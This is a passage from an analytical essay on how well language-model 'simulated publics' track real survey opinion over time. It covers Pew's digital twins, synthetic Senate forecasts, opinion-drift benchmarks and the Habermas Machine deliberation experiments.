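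The war with Iran is the study's clearest test of whether novelty makes the twins less accurate, because it began after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Pew reports errors of 10 to 19 points for the whole public on that subject, mostly close to the study's average of 12. Novelty may therefore have made the twins worse, but they were already doing badly on subjects that pollsters have asked about for years. Pew chose these questions as examples of failure, so they make the twins look worse than a random selection would.

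### A different model, different errors

Pew also ran the January survey with GPT-5.1 in place of Opus. Both models stood in for the same 6,700 people, so comparing them shows how much the results depend on the model.

| January 2026 survey | People | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| Their side in politics has been losing more often than winning | 63% | 63% | 100% |
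| Most big issues have clear solutions | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| Trump voters who approve of him | 84% | 99% | 97% |
| Trump voters who approve very strongly | 65% | 46% | 88% |

Pew Research Center listed the questions on which models came within 5 points of the human answers on average. The list includes Trump's approval rating and the acceptability of masks. Opus missed these by 9 and 21 points, so GPT-5.1 appears to be the model that came close.

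This weakens the case for blaming those two misses on the model's age. A researcher who had tried only GPT-5.1 on them might have concluded that simulated publics keep up with events very well. The two models may have different training cutoffs, so the comparison is not fully controlled. But if GPT-5.1 had done better because its information was more recent, it should also have done better on other current questions. Instead, it simulated every American as dissatisfied with the country, and its average error over the whole January survey was 13.3 points, compared with 11.4 for Opus.

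GPT-5.1 was also nearly as wrong as Opus about Trump voters. If its overall approval figure was close, the two models must have differed mainly on people who had not voted for him.

Pew found no topic on which either model was reliably better, but GPT-5.1 tended to give answers at the ends of a scale and Opus answers in the middle. In the survey, about two-thirds of Americans were concerned about the price of petrol, split evenly between "very" and "somewhat". Both models estimated that nearly everyone was concerned, but most people were very concerned in GPT-5.1's estimates and somewhat concerned in Opus's. The choice of model can also change the direction of a result. In the survey, 74% of Republicans had a favourable view of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Opus put this at 85%, while GPT-5.1 estimated that 63% of Republicans had an unfavourable view.

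The twins' steady 46% is therefore weak evidence about either accuracy or opinion. *Consistently Wrong*, on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), describes an experiment in which Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr asked people about plant-based meat in three weekly surveys and generated 21 simulated samples with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. Simulated samples could become good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming as good at reproducing the human results.

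Simulated survey results can also change when public opinion has not. Bisbee, Clinton, Dorff and colleagues found in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (2024) that the same prompt to ChatGPT gave significantly different results over three months. Someone tracking a simulated public could mistake such a change for a shift in real people's opinions.

### Old party patterns and new issues

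*Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling* (Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier, 2023) reports an early experiment that offers a clearer case of a model that had missed something. The experiment compared about 56,000 simulated answers from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, with answers from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. On familiar subjects such as abortion and the Supreme Court, the simulated answers divided along party lines much as the human ones did.

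GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, five months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. When asked about American involvement in the war, the model portrayed conservatives as supportive and liberals as opposed, but among real people liberals were more supportive than conservatives.

The model had no examples of liberals and conservatives discussing this war, but its training data included many discussions of earlier ones. Conservatives had been much more willing than liberals to support the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for instance. The model made this mistake by applying that pattern to Ukraine, where it no longer held. Anyone relying on the politics of the previous two decades could have made the same guess.

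A model can predict overall support correctly even when it reverses the views of two groups. Suppose liberals and conservatives are equally numerous, and 70% of liberals but only 40% of conservatives support a policy. A model that swaps the two figures will still correctly predict 55% support overall. Officials who used it as a consent proxy would expect most objections to come from liberals, when most would come from conservatives.

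A later article from Harvard's Ash Center, in which the researchers look back on this work, praises language models' ability to generalise to new survey topics but warns that their answers may be inaccurate. The same ability produced the error on Ukraine. When a new issue divides people as older ones did, the old pattern gives accurate results, and the model's answers seem well informed about something that is not in its data. On the strikes against Iran, Pew's twins were exactly right about Democrats. They correctly showed that most Republicans were in favour, but put the share at 93% instead of 67%.

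Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, tested several OpenAI models for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of human respondents. Morris used a June 2025 survey of 1,500 American adults and deliberately included an issue with no strong party pattern for the models to carry over. The models were given a short description of each respondent, covering matters such as age, race, education, income, state and party, and asked how that person would answer.

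One question, about the "Abundance Agenda", was whether there should be limits on the local zoning rules that stop developers from building flats and terraced houses. The agenda is a set of ideas for Democratic politicians that includes making it easier to build homes. Morris chose the question because the debate over the agenda came after GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff, which he gives as September 2024.

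| | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know or not sure | 29% | 0% |

Excluding people who were unsure, 39% of respondents wanted to limit the rules and 61% wanted to keep them, so the model still had the wrong side ahead. Its estimate of Trump's approval was closer, at 39%, only 3 points below the actual figure.

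Morris changed more than the date, so the contrast is weaker evidence for the effect of the cutoff than it looks. He picked GPT-4o-mini because it performed best of the models he tried, whose average errors ranged from 4 to 23 points, so its good result on approval partly reflects that choice. Zoning is also an old subject, even if the agenda was new. Morris did not ask the same question before the cutoff, and the model might have been just as wrong about it then. He points out that simulated samples do poorly when opinions don't follow party lines, which would be true of many old questions too.

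Giving the model more information did not reliably help. When Morris added the answers of 50 real respondents to the prompt, the model's average error rose from 4 points to 6. For Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, researchers had GPT-5 reason step by step and gave it records of whether each person had voted in the past and, according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, that person's actual view of Trump's tariffs. The results still did not consistently match the human survey, and the extra information sometimes made them worse.

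Verasight has a commercial interest in these findings, since simulated respondents compete with its product. Its results are similar to Pew's on several points, including the shortage of undecided answers.

### Fourteen Senate elections

Election results can be used to check synthetic polls without relying on another survey. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns forecast 14 competitive US Senate races in November 2026. They fixed their forecasts five weeks before election day, so the results could not be in any model's training data. Earlier work often lacked this safeguard. Morris and colleagues cite a well-known study by Argyle and colleagues (2023) in which simulated voters matched survey respondents' real choices 90% of the time, but in past elections.

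They began with a table of 21 million combinations of characteristics, showing how many people in each state have each one. They adjusted the table to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on how many Americans identify with each party. They then drew 1,000 imaginary voters per state from it and used an OpenAI model, GPT-6-sol, to estimate how likely each was to vote for each side.

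| Forecasts from five weeks before the election | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses more weight. The researchers calculated it from preliminary returns.

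The simulated voters did modestly worse than the polls. Much of the difference comes from their stronger lean towards the Republicans. Correcting each method for its average lean would have left typical errors of about 6.0 points for the simulated voters and 5.1 points for the polls. With only 14 races, a difference of one correctly called winner could easily be luck.

The simulation leaned towards the party that won in 2024, as one would expect from a model whose information ended that year, but polls taken in 2026 leaned the same way. Some of the shared error may come from voters who decided in the last five weeks, or from who turned out to vote. At most, the simulation's extra lean of about 2 points might reflect outdated information.

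Verasight also compared its simulated voters with actual voters in the CNN Voter Poll. The simulation usually got the direction of differences between groups right but understated their size. Its largest errors were for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. A model that relies on party and past votes has the least information about these groups.

This was also an easier task than predicting consent to a new rule. The researchers could adjust their simulated electorate using a recent election and new survey data on party identification, and most voters choose between the same two parties every time. A model predicting whether people will accept a rule about what an AI agent may do with their files has no earlier election, and usually no party label, to draw on.

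### What one later survey cannot separate

Public opinion can move far enough in a few months to make an accurate model inaccurate. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026) reports the center's first survey on the subject, from January. Pew's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) reports quite different answers to the same questions by August.

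| Share saying data centres are mostly bad for | January 2026 | August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | +15 points |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | +12 points |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | +19 points |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | +9 points |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | +9 points |

On the environment, the increase was 16 points among Republicans, 12 among Democrats and 18 in rural areas, where developers plan to build most of the new centres. Past party patterns would have been little help in predicting the increase, because both parties moved in the same direction.

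Pew's twins did not take the August survey. But a simulated public that was exactly right about the environment in January, and did not change, would have been 15 points too low by August, a bigger error than the twins' average of 12. A simulated public that gave 54% in January would have been 15 points too high then and exactly right in August. A researcher who had only the August survey would prefer the second simulated public, although it was right only because public opinion had moved.

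Most of the tests described here have only one human survey for each question, or have earlier surveys but no simulated answers from the same model to compare with them. They measure total error well but lack the baseline needed to separate initial error from drift. A series of surveys over several years would help, as long as the model's answers to the earlier ones are not just recalled from published results.

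Measuring drift well, as surveys have for data centres, does not identify its cause. Protests against new data centres spread during 2026, and some state and local politicians spoke out against the centres while Trump supported them. Two surveys cannot show how much each of these affected opinion. A published simulated figure, like the one in Town B, would have been one more influence that the surveys could not separate from the others.

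Pew avoided that complication by running its twins after the human surveys had closed, so the twins' answers could not have influenced the people they imitated. That order was right for measuring accuracy, but when a consent proxy is in regular use, officials publish or act on its prediction before anyone surveys the public again.

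## Whether models can follow opinion over the years

Most comparisons with recent surveys lack a baseline from before the training cutoff. Long-running surveys provide one because they repeat the same question in the same country every few years. Researchers can ask a model to estimate the answers for each year and check whether its estimates change when opinion did. This is easier than forecasting because the changes happened before the model's training data ended.

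### The same question in two different years

Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, assembled 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries. Each pair contains one country's answers to the same question in two different years between 1985 and 2022. The results come from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, and exclude people who answered "don't know".

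The pairs record the share of people who gave each answer, because opinion can move a long way without changing which answer is most common. In Bangladesh in 1996, 70.1% of people thought army rule was a very bad way to govern. By 2018 only 38.9% thought so, but "very bad" was still the most common answer. In 68% of the pairs where opinion shifted, the most common answer stayed the same.

Saha and colleagues measure the size of a shift with the earth mover's distance, which Perdomo and colleagues use to compare populations. Here it runs from 0 to 1. For a question with K evenly spaced answers, the distance between two surveys is

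W = Σ |F_new(j) − F_old(j)| / (K − 1)

where F(j) is the share of people who chose answer j or any answer before it, and the sum covers every answer except the last. In the Bangladesh example, these running totals changed by 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 points. Their average is about 25 points, so the distance is 0.25. For a yes-or-no question, the distance is just the change in the share of people who say yes.

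A pair counts as stable if the distance is 0.03 or less, a moderate shift if it is above 0.03 but below 0.10, a strong shift if it is at least 0.10 but below 0.20, and a very strong shift if it is 0.20 or more. The 15-point rise in the share of Americans who thought data centres were bad for the environment would be a strong shift if the question had been yes-or-no.

The researchers gave six models the country, the year and the question, and asked what percentage of people chose each answer. They first removed the quarter of cases in which a model's estimate without a year was furthest from every available survey, so that the results would not simply reflect ignorance of a country. An estimate counted as right if it was within 0.10 of the real result. The table shows how often five of the models were right about both years.

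| Right about both years | Stable | Moderate shift | Strong shift | Very strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.1% | 47.8% | 22.8% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 55.9% | 31.1% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 54.3% | 44.4% | 23.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 68.3% | 56.2% | 30.9% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.3% | 66.4% | 37.0% | 19.5% |
| One undated estimate used for both years (range for all six models) | 64–88% | 48–68% | 16–25% | 0% |

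GPT-5.4 did best in every column, but still got both years right in fewer than one in five of the very strong shifts. Qwen3.5 did worse than the older GPT-4o, so newer models were not always better.

Part of the decline is arithmetic, because no single estimate can be within 0.10 of two surveys that are more than 0.20 apart. A model that gives the same estimate for both years must therefore miss at least one of them. The models did better than that on the larger shifts, so they contain some information about how opinion changed. But on stable and moderate pairs, they were less accurate with a year in the prompt than without one. They also predicted noticeable changes in about a third of the stable pairs, where there had been almost no change.

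In 80% to 87% of the pairs with at least a moderate shift, both of a model's estimates were closer to the survey from the same one of the two years. Depending on the model, 10% to 56% of these pairs got exactly the same estimate for both years. When the estimates differed, they usually moved in the right direction on large shifts, but not far enough.

Accuracy also varied by subject. For strong and very strong shifts on family and life priorities, models got the direction right in 82% to 94% of cases. On democracy and social inequality, they were right only about 50% of the time, roughly the same as guessing. A consent proxy for public rules would probably face more questions about democracy and inequality than about family and life priorities.

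Average accuracy can hide a model's failure to follow changes in opinion. On very strong shifts, Llama was right about the older year 42.5% of the time and the newer year 44.1% of the time, but it was right about both only 11.5% of the time. *SocioBench* (2025) reports that accuracy on survey rounds about a decade apart differed by only 1 to 2 points on subjects such as religion. However, a model can be similarly accurate in both rounds without having followed the change between them.

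A tolerance of 0.10 is also loose for judging consent. On a yes-or-no question, a model that predicts 55% acceptance counts as right when the real figure is 45%. At a tolerance of 0.05, Llama was right about both years in only 19% of the stable pairs.

The training cutoff does not explain these results, because the surveys end in 2022 and all six models came out in 2024 or later. For most pairs, their training data presumably included plenty of text from both years. However, many of the pairs span a decade or more, and opinion usually moves less over a few months. A model that always gives the same answer can therefore stay accurate for a while if it starts out right.

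### Yearly surveys and daily questions

Two other studies used shorter intervals. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) simulated a yearly survey of staff in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. The training organisation SANS ran the surveys from 2017 to 2025, though no report was available for 2020. Seven models each estimated the answers for each year ten times.

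One of the models was GPT-3.5-turbo, whose training data ended in 2021. It should have done better on surveys before that date if it had memorised the published reports, and worse on later ones if its knowledge had gone out of date. Giarimpampa and colleagues found neither pattern in any of the models, and describe the simulated answers as "stable but time-insensitive". Repeated runs of a model agreed closely with each other, but the results were far from the human answers in every year.

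The researchers observed that the simulated answers changed little from year to year. Their main measure was the distance between the simulated and real answers each year, and a steady distance does not prove this alone, because the simulated answers could have moved in step with the profession while remaining equally wrong. The missing break at the cutoff is harder to interpret, because when a model is already badly wrong about the years it has data for, any extra error from being out of date may be too small to notice.

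*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) looks at opinion that changes much faster: voters' views of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump during the 2024 US presidential campaign. It uses language models' predictions, collected almost every day during the campaign, of the share of voters with a favourable opinion of each candidate, and compares them with five polls taken between July and October.

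All nine model versions that gave usable answers about Harris overstated her popularity. Their median estimate was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polling average, and GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo gave estimates well above 80%. Errors about Trump were smaller, with estimates too high compared with some polls and too low compared with others.

GPT-4o's estimate for Trump never changed throughout the period, much as Pew's twins gave him 46% approval in both January and April 2026. A version of Claude with internet access changed its estimate almost every day. Parikh and colleagues suggest that models had so much information about Trump that their estimates either stayed fixed or, with internet access, shifted easily in response to conflicting news.

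The lack of movement is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because they were asked to predict how voters would answer an exit poll after the election. A model could reasonably keep the same forecast while opinion rose and fell. Five polls are also too few to judge whether daily changes were correct. The errors about Harris are clearer evidence, because the polls showed opinion of her split almost evenly, while the models overestimated it throughout the campaign.

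### One era or a blend

If models don't follow opinion from year to year, it is unclear which year their answers describe. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Emulate or Estimate?* while comparing two ways to simulate a public. In "emulation", a model answers as one person at a time and the researchers add up the answers. In "estimation", the model states the percentages directly.

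Researchers tested three pairs of models on 59 questions about the economy. Each pair had a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and a version with further training as an assistant. The base models were better at emulation, and the assistants were generally better at estimation.

The survey dated from 2019, but the models were trained on text written up to 2024 or 2025. Grief-Albert and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the models reproduced the opinions of a particular era or a blend of several. Some of the measured error for both kinds of model could therefore come from the mismatch in dates.

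In ChronoCulture, when the prompt gave no year, the models' estimates were closest to the newest survey in only 46% to 48% of cases and closest to an earlier one in the rest. This is suggestive, but it doesn't settle whether models can follow opinion over the years, because an estimate can match an earlier survey by coincidence. If support for a policy was 30% in 2000, 50% in 2010 and 70% in 2020, a model that averages everything it has read might answer 50%, which matches 2010 even though the model has no particular knowledge of that year.

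Opinion drift starts from the period that a model's data describe, but a model that blends opinions from different years has no single period. Its estimate could be years out of date on the day of the training cutoff, and adding another year of text might barely change it. Asking for the latest opinion doesn't reliably help either. In ChronoCulture, naming the older year improved estimates when the shift was very strong, but naming the newer year made little difference, however large the shift was.

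### Training on dated survey answers

One remedy is to supply a model with survey answers labelled by year. Kim and Lee (2023) did this in *AI-Augmented Surveys* with the General Social Survey, using answers from 68,846 Americans to 3,699 questions between 1972 and 2021. They reduced every answer to one of two options, such as agree or disagree.

The system represents the question, the person and the year as three lists of numbers. Alpaca-7B, a language model whose parameters stay fixed, turns the wording of the question into the first list. The system learns the other two from the survey, so that people with similar answers get similar numbers, as do years with similar answers. A smaller network then combines the three lists to predict whether the person would agree.

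Kim and Lee tested the system by hiding different parts of the data. They measured individual predictions by AUC, the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen "agree" answer above a randomly chosen "disagree" one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| What the researchers hid | AUC | Predicted percentages within 5 points of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Some people's answers to a question | 0.868 | 91.9% |
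| Everyone's answers to a question in a given year | 0.862 | 73.6% |
| Everyone's answers to a question in all years | 0.701 | 17.5% |

The system filled in missing years well, even when the hidden year came after every other year the survey had asked the question. In those cases its average error was 4.9 points, compared with 3.4 points for years in the middle of a series.

When the researchers hid a question for 2010, for example, the system still had the same people's answers to other questions from that year, so it wasn't quite forecasting. Its predictions relied heavily on those answers. Scrambling the information about people reduced the AUC from 0.857 to 0.720, while scrambling the years reduced it only to 0.849. The method does use new opinion, but it needs a recent large survey to do so. It also assumes that the hidden question still relates to the others roughly as it did before.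 If opinion on a single issue suddenly changes, the other answers may not show it.

Kim and Lee also fitted a trend line to each question's past results. This much simpler method was about as accurate overall, with an average error of 3.0 points compared with 3.8 for their system. The language model was more useful when data were scarce. A trend line needs at least two earlier results, and with exactly two, the system's average error was 4.7 points, compared with 5.5 for the best trend line.

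In years when the General Social Survey hadn't asked a question, the predictions differed from other organisations' polls by 12.0 points on average. The survey's own results differed from those polls by 11.2 points even when both asked the same question in the same year, so the comparison can't reveal much about smaller errors in the predictions.

The last row of the table matters most for a consent proxy, because a new rule raises a question that nobody has asked before. On such questions, the system came within 5 points only about one time in six, and within 10 points only about a third of the time.

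### Recent news and earlier polls

Another approach is to keep training the model on current news. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) took BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, and trained it further on a week of coronavirus stories from one news outlet. They then gave it a sentence about closing businesses, with a word missing, and measured how much the stories had changed the probability of it filling the gap with "necessary".

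The team compared these scores with surveys of each outlet's audience from March, April and June 2020. The correlation was 0.458, compared with 0.274 for BERT without the news. Recent news helped, but most of the variation in people's answers remained unexplained.

The method was much weaker on consumer confidence, where the correlation was 0.104 over two years of monthly surveys. The correlation reached 0.376 on questions about how the country's economy had been doing, but the method didn't work for questions about how people's own circumstances had changed. Chu and colleagues point out that people answer the latter questions more from personal experience than from the news. The same problem would arise with a rule that affects daily life, since journalists may not report how people experience it.

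This method picks up new media coverage, which is related to new opinion but not the same thing. The researchers also needed existing survey answers to convert the scores into percentages. Their weekly estimates show the share of *New York Times* readers who thought the virus was a minor threat falling from about 45% in late January 2020 to about 25% a few months later. The later figures fit the surveys, but the surveys in the study began in March, so they can't confirm where the decline started. If a newspaper reports a consent proxy's own prediction, a model trained on that newspaper will be trained on that prediction too.

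A cheaper alternative is to let the model search the web when it answers. In the 2024 election study, versions with internet access changed their estimates more often but were not consistently more accurate, and they still overstated Harris's popularity. Gemini 1.0 Pro with internet access was among the least biased about her, but Gemini without internet access refused to answer the question, so it is unclear whether the search results helped.

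Models may also base their answers on polls. Claude 3.5 Sonnet once predicted that 42% of voters would view Harris favourably, and its written explanation assumed a slight improvement on current polls. A model that has the right poll may give a good answer by adjusting it slightly, but the pollster still measured the opinion. Models also don't always use survey data well. Morris found that adding real people's answers to the prompt made GPT-4o-mini less accurate.

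Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *Matching-LLM*, combined old survey data with the model's answers after it had given them. For each person in a newer survey, they found someone of similar age, education, income and so on in the previous one. Their estimate was

M = hH + (1 − h)L

where H is the earlier person's answer, L is GPT-4o's answer and h is the weight on the old data. They chose the weight that best fitted people's real answers to 14 questions in the newer survey, which was 0.23 for the United States and 0.31 for China. They then applied it to six other questions.

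The mixture was closer to the real average than GPT-4o alone in 11 of 12 comparisons. In China, though, adding the language model to the old answers made the estimates worse on all six questions. The method also needed new survey answers to set the weight, although it could then use that weight on other questions.

Jiang and colleagues tried something similar on the 2024 US presidential election, this time mixing GPT-4o's predictions with the average of the previous two elections. The Republicans won 312 electoral votes. The mixture predicted 310, GPT-4o alone 319 and the past results alone 291. The mixture was closest on the total, but it got two states wrong, as many as the past results alone. The result also depends on the choice of weight. The researchers used 0.82, the bottom of their estimated range, although the weight that best fitted the 2020 election was about 0.90.

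These results suggest that a consent proxy should at least do better than repeating the last survey. Old data can correct a model's fixed biases, but they contain no information about what has changed since. To account for those changes, developers can correct the proxy with responses from a new sample of people.

### When the model changes and opinion does not

Updating a model can also change its answers for reasons unrelated to public opinion. Bisbee and colleagues reported in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* that ChatGPT's answers had shifted, but this may only mean that OpenAI had altered the product.

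For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same prompts every day from mid-September 2026 and also asked for its training cutoff. The answer was usually January 2026, but on six days it was the end of August. On exactly those days, the model's comments were longer and its average score for the proposed reforms was 3.41 instead of 3.67.

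A model's statement of its cutoff isn't reliable, but the two changes happened together, which suggests that users were getting a different model or configuration under the same name. They had no way to notice except by asking the model about itself. The study collected the model's own judgements rather than simulated public opinion, but a simulated public run on the same service could have been affected too.

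Not every update has this effect. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on a personality test stayed stable for about four months, across two versions of the model. But researchers can't know in advance which answers an update will affect. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), studies of simulated respondents usually report only one version of each model, so they can't show how much the version matters.

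Running the old and new versions of a model side by side helps researchers tell whether a shift comes from an update. For example, a simulated public might show 52% support for a rule in March and 58% in June, after an update. If the March version still gives 52% when researchers rerun it in June with the same prompt, the 6-point rise comes from the update. This comparison requires access to the old version. Researchers can keep a copy of a model whose parameters are public, but a company can withdraw a commercial model at any time.

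Even this comparison doesn't show whether the public has changed. The new version's answers may reflect a real shift in opinion or only a difference between the models. Keeping the old version makes the figures comparable over time, but without new information it will keep producing 52% even if opinion changes. With either version, finding out whether opinion has changed requires surveying people in June.

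## Experiments with AI-written consensus statements: the Habermas Machine

Reading texts that a model selected because it predicted people would agree with them might change what those people think. Comparisons with surveys can't show whether this happens. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) measured people's opinions before and after they read such texts.

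The team, mostly at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, built the Habermas Machine, the mediator in the experiment by Jarrett and colleagues. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Each member of a group gives the system an opinion in private, then reads the statements it writes from the group's opinions. Members don't talk to each other or read each other's opinions.

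The researchers collected their data from 5,734 UK adults in 2023. Both parts of the system are versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so the results are weak evidence of how persuasive or accurate a newer model would be in the same role.

### From five opinions to one statement

A group usually has five members and discusses three questions in about an hour. One question was whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16. Each question goes through these steps:

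| Step | What happens | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words | |
| 2 | A language model writes 16 candidate statements for the group | |
| 3 | A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and a voting rule picks a winner | Predicted endorsement |
| 4 | Members rate and rank several statements that won in step 3 | Members' votes |
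| 5 | Each member privately writes a critique of the top statement | |
| 6 | The system writes revised statements and selects among them as in steps 2 and 3 | Predicted endorsement |
| 7 | Members rate and rank the revised statements | Members' votes |
| 8 | Members choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one | Members' votes |

Simulated endorsement therefore decides what people see at two points, before each round of real voting.

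The model that writes the candidate statements has 70 billion parameters. According to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, the researchers trained it in three rounds, each with new participants. They fine-tuned it on its own earlier statements that people had rated above 5 out of 7 for quality.

The model that predicts the rankings is a personalised reward model, which estimates how strongly one particular person would endorse a given text. It is much smaller, with 1.4 billion parameters. It reads the question, one member's opinion and one candidate statement, and produces a score r. The researchers trained it on rankings by earlier participants, which they broke up into pairs. The probability that a person ranks statement A above statement B is

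P(A above B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning scores into preferences. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the person should prefer A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

Ordering the candidates by score gives one predicted ranking for each member. The system combines these rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the candidates two at a time. Suppose there are only three candidates, and the reward model predicts these rankings:

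| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 4 and 5 | C | B | A |

Three of the five members prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C, so B wins even though only one member ranks it first. If the comparisons form a cycle, so that no candidate beats all the others, the winner depends on how strong the victories are. Tessler and colleagues chose this rule because it prevents similar candidates from splitting the vote, which would otherwise be a problem with 16 texts by the same model.

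The winner can depend on a single prediction. If the reward model wrongly predicts that member 3 prefers A to B, A wins instead of B by three to two, and the group may never see B. According to the LessWrong explainer, the full system normally gives members four statements to rank. Each has won a separate simulated election among 16 candidates, so the group sees 4 of 64. Members' votes can correct a wrong prediction about those four but can't bring back a statement the reward model has already removed.

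The system's designers have since written that the simulated election did more than any other part to produce statements that groups strongly endorsed. The reward model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger model that the researchers had only prompted for the task.

### Statements by the machine and by human mediators

To compare the system with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one random member of each group its mediator. The mediators, who were not professionals, were trained to write group statements and earned a bonus whenever the group liked their statement best. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the Habermas Machine, but nobody wrote critiques.

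Members preferred the machine's statement in 56% of comparisons. The 95% confidence interval from the researchers' statistical model ran from about 54% to 61%, so the advantage is probably real but not large. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the figure as the share of participants who preferred AI statements. That is a different measure, because the 56% could have come from every participant choosing the machine's statement slightly more often than not.

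The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and length affected people's ratings. Members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The panel's ratings of the two kinds of statement did not differ significantly on whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority.

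Critiques improved the statements too. In the three main sets of groups (1,692 people), members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people valued the later statement more only because they had put effort into it, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank new statements, some from a system that had received the critiques and some from one that hadn't. People gave higher rankings to the statements that used their critiques.

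These results concern what people think of a text. People can endorse a text more strongly without changing their minds about the issue, and the researchers measured changes of mind separately.

### How far opinions moved

Participants rated their agreement with a position on each issue, such as "Taxes are too high", on a seven-point scale before the first question and again after the last. The researchers then calculated a group agreement index for each issue, which is the difference between the percentages of members who agree and disagree. A group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two, 60 if it splits four to one, and 100 if it is unanimous.

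Average group agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main sets of groups. When one member of a group of five moves from the minority to the majority, the agreement index for that group rises by 40 points. An average rise of 8 points is therefore equivalent to one person switching in every fifth discussion and nobody else changing sides. The effect on unanimity looks larger, with the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rising from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first set.

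Participants also reported that their view had not changed in 60% of rounds and had moved closer to the group's in 30%. Yet in two-thirds of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. Some presumably found that the machine had put their existing view into better words.

The index can rise sharply without any change in a group's average opinion. If three members are at +3 and two at −1 on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), the average is 1.4. If everybody then moves halfway towards the average, three end up at 2.2 and two at 0.2. The average is still 1.4, but all five are now on the "agree" side, so an official who counted acceptances would see support go from 60% to 100%.

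In the experiment, opinion shifted towards the majority as well as towards the middle. Members disagreed at the start in about 77% of the main groups' rounds. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the set of groups, and the minority side in 20% to 26%. Participants' ratings also moved towards the majority position on average.

The statements reflected minority opinions as well as majority ones. The researchers measured this with a sentence encoder, a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, and used it to place each text on a line between "yes" and "no" answers to the question. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. That weight rose to 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques, even though members' own views moved, on balance, towards the majority.

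### What moved them

Members could have changed their minds because they learned other people's reasons, learned which side most of the group was on, were swayed by the statement's wording, or thought again when writing a critique. Three of the experiment's conditions combine these influences in different ways.

| | Main groups | Opinion-sharing groups | Rounds in which members preferred the human mediator's statement |
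|---|---|---|---|
| Members read each other's opinions | No | Yes | No |
| Members read group statements | Yes | No | Yes |
| Members wrote critiques | Yes | No | No |
| Change in group agreement | Up 6 to 9 points | No significant change | Similar convergence |

The opinion-sharing groups are the most informative comparison. In these 75 groups, 372 people wrote opinions as usual but then rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Their agreement index fell by half a point, which could easily be chance. So reading other people's reasons was not enough to increase agreement within a group, at least in this form and in an hour.

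These opinion-sharing groups also show that the rise elsewhere was not just a result of answering the same survey twice. But they were recruited separately and had neither group statements nor critiques, so the gap of 6 to 10 points between them and the main groups is the combined effect of statements and critiques. The gap also does not measure the machine's influence against no contact at all, because people in the opinion-sharing groups had read what the others thought.

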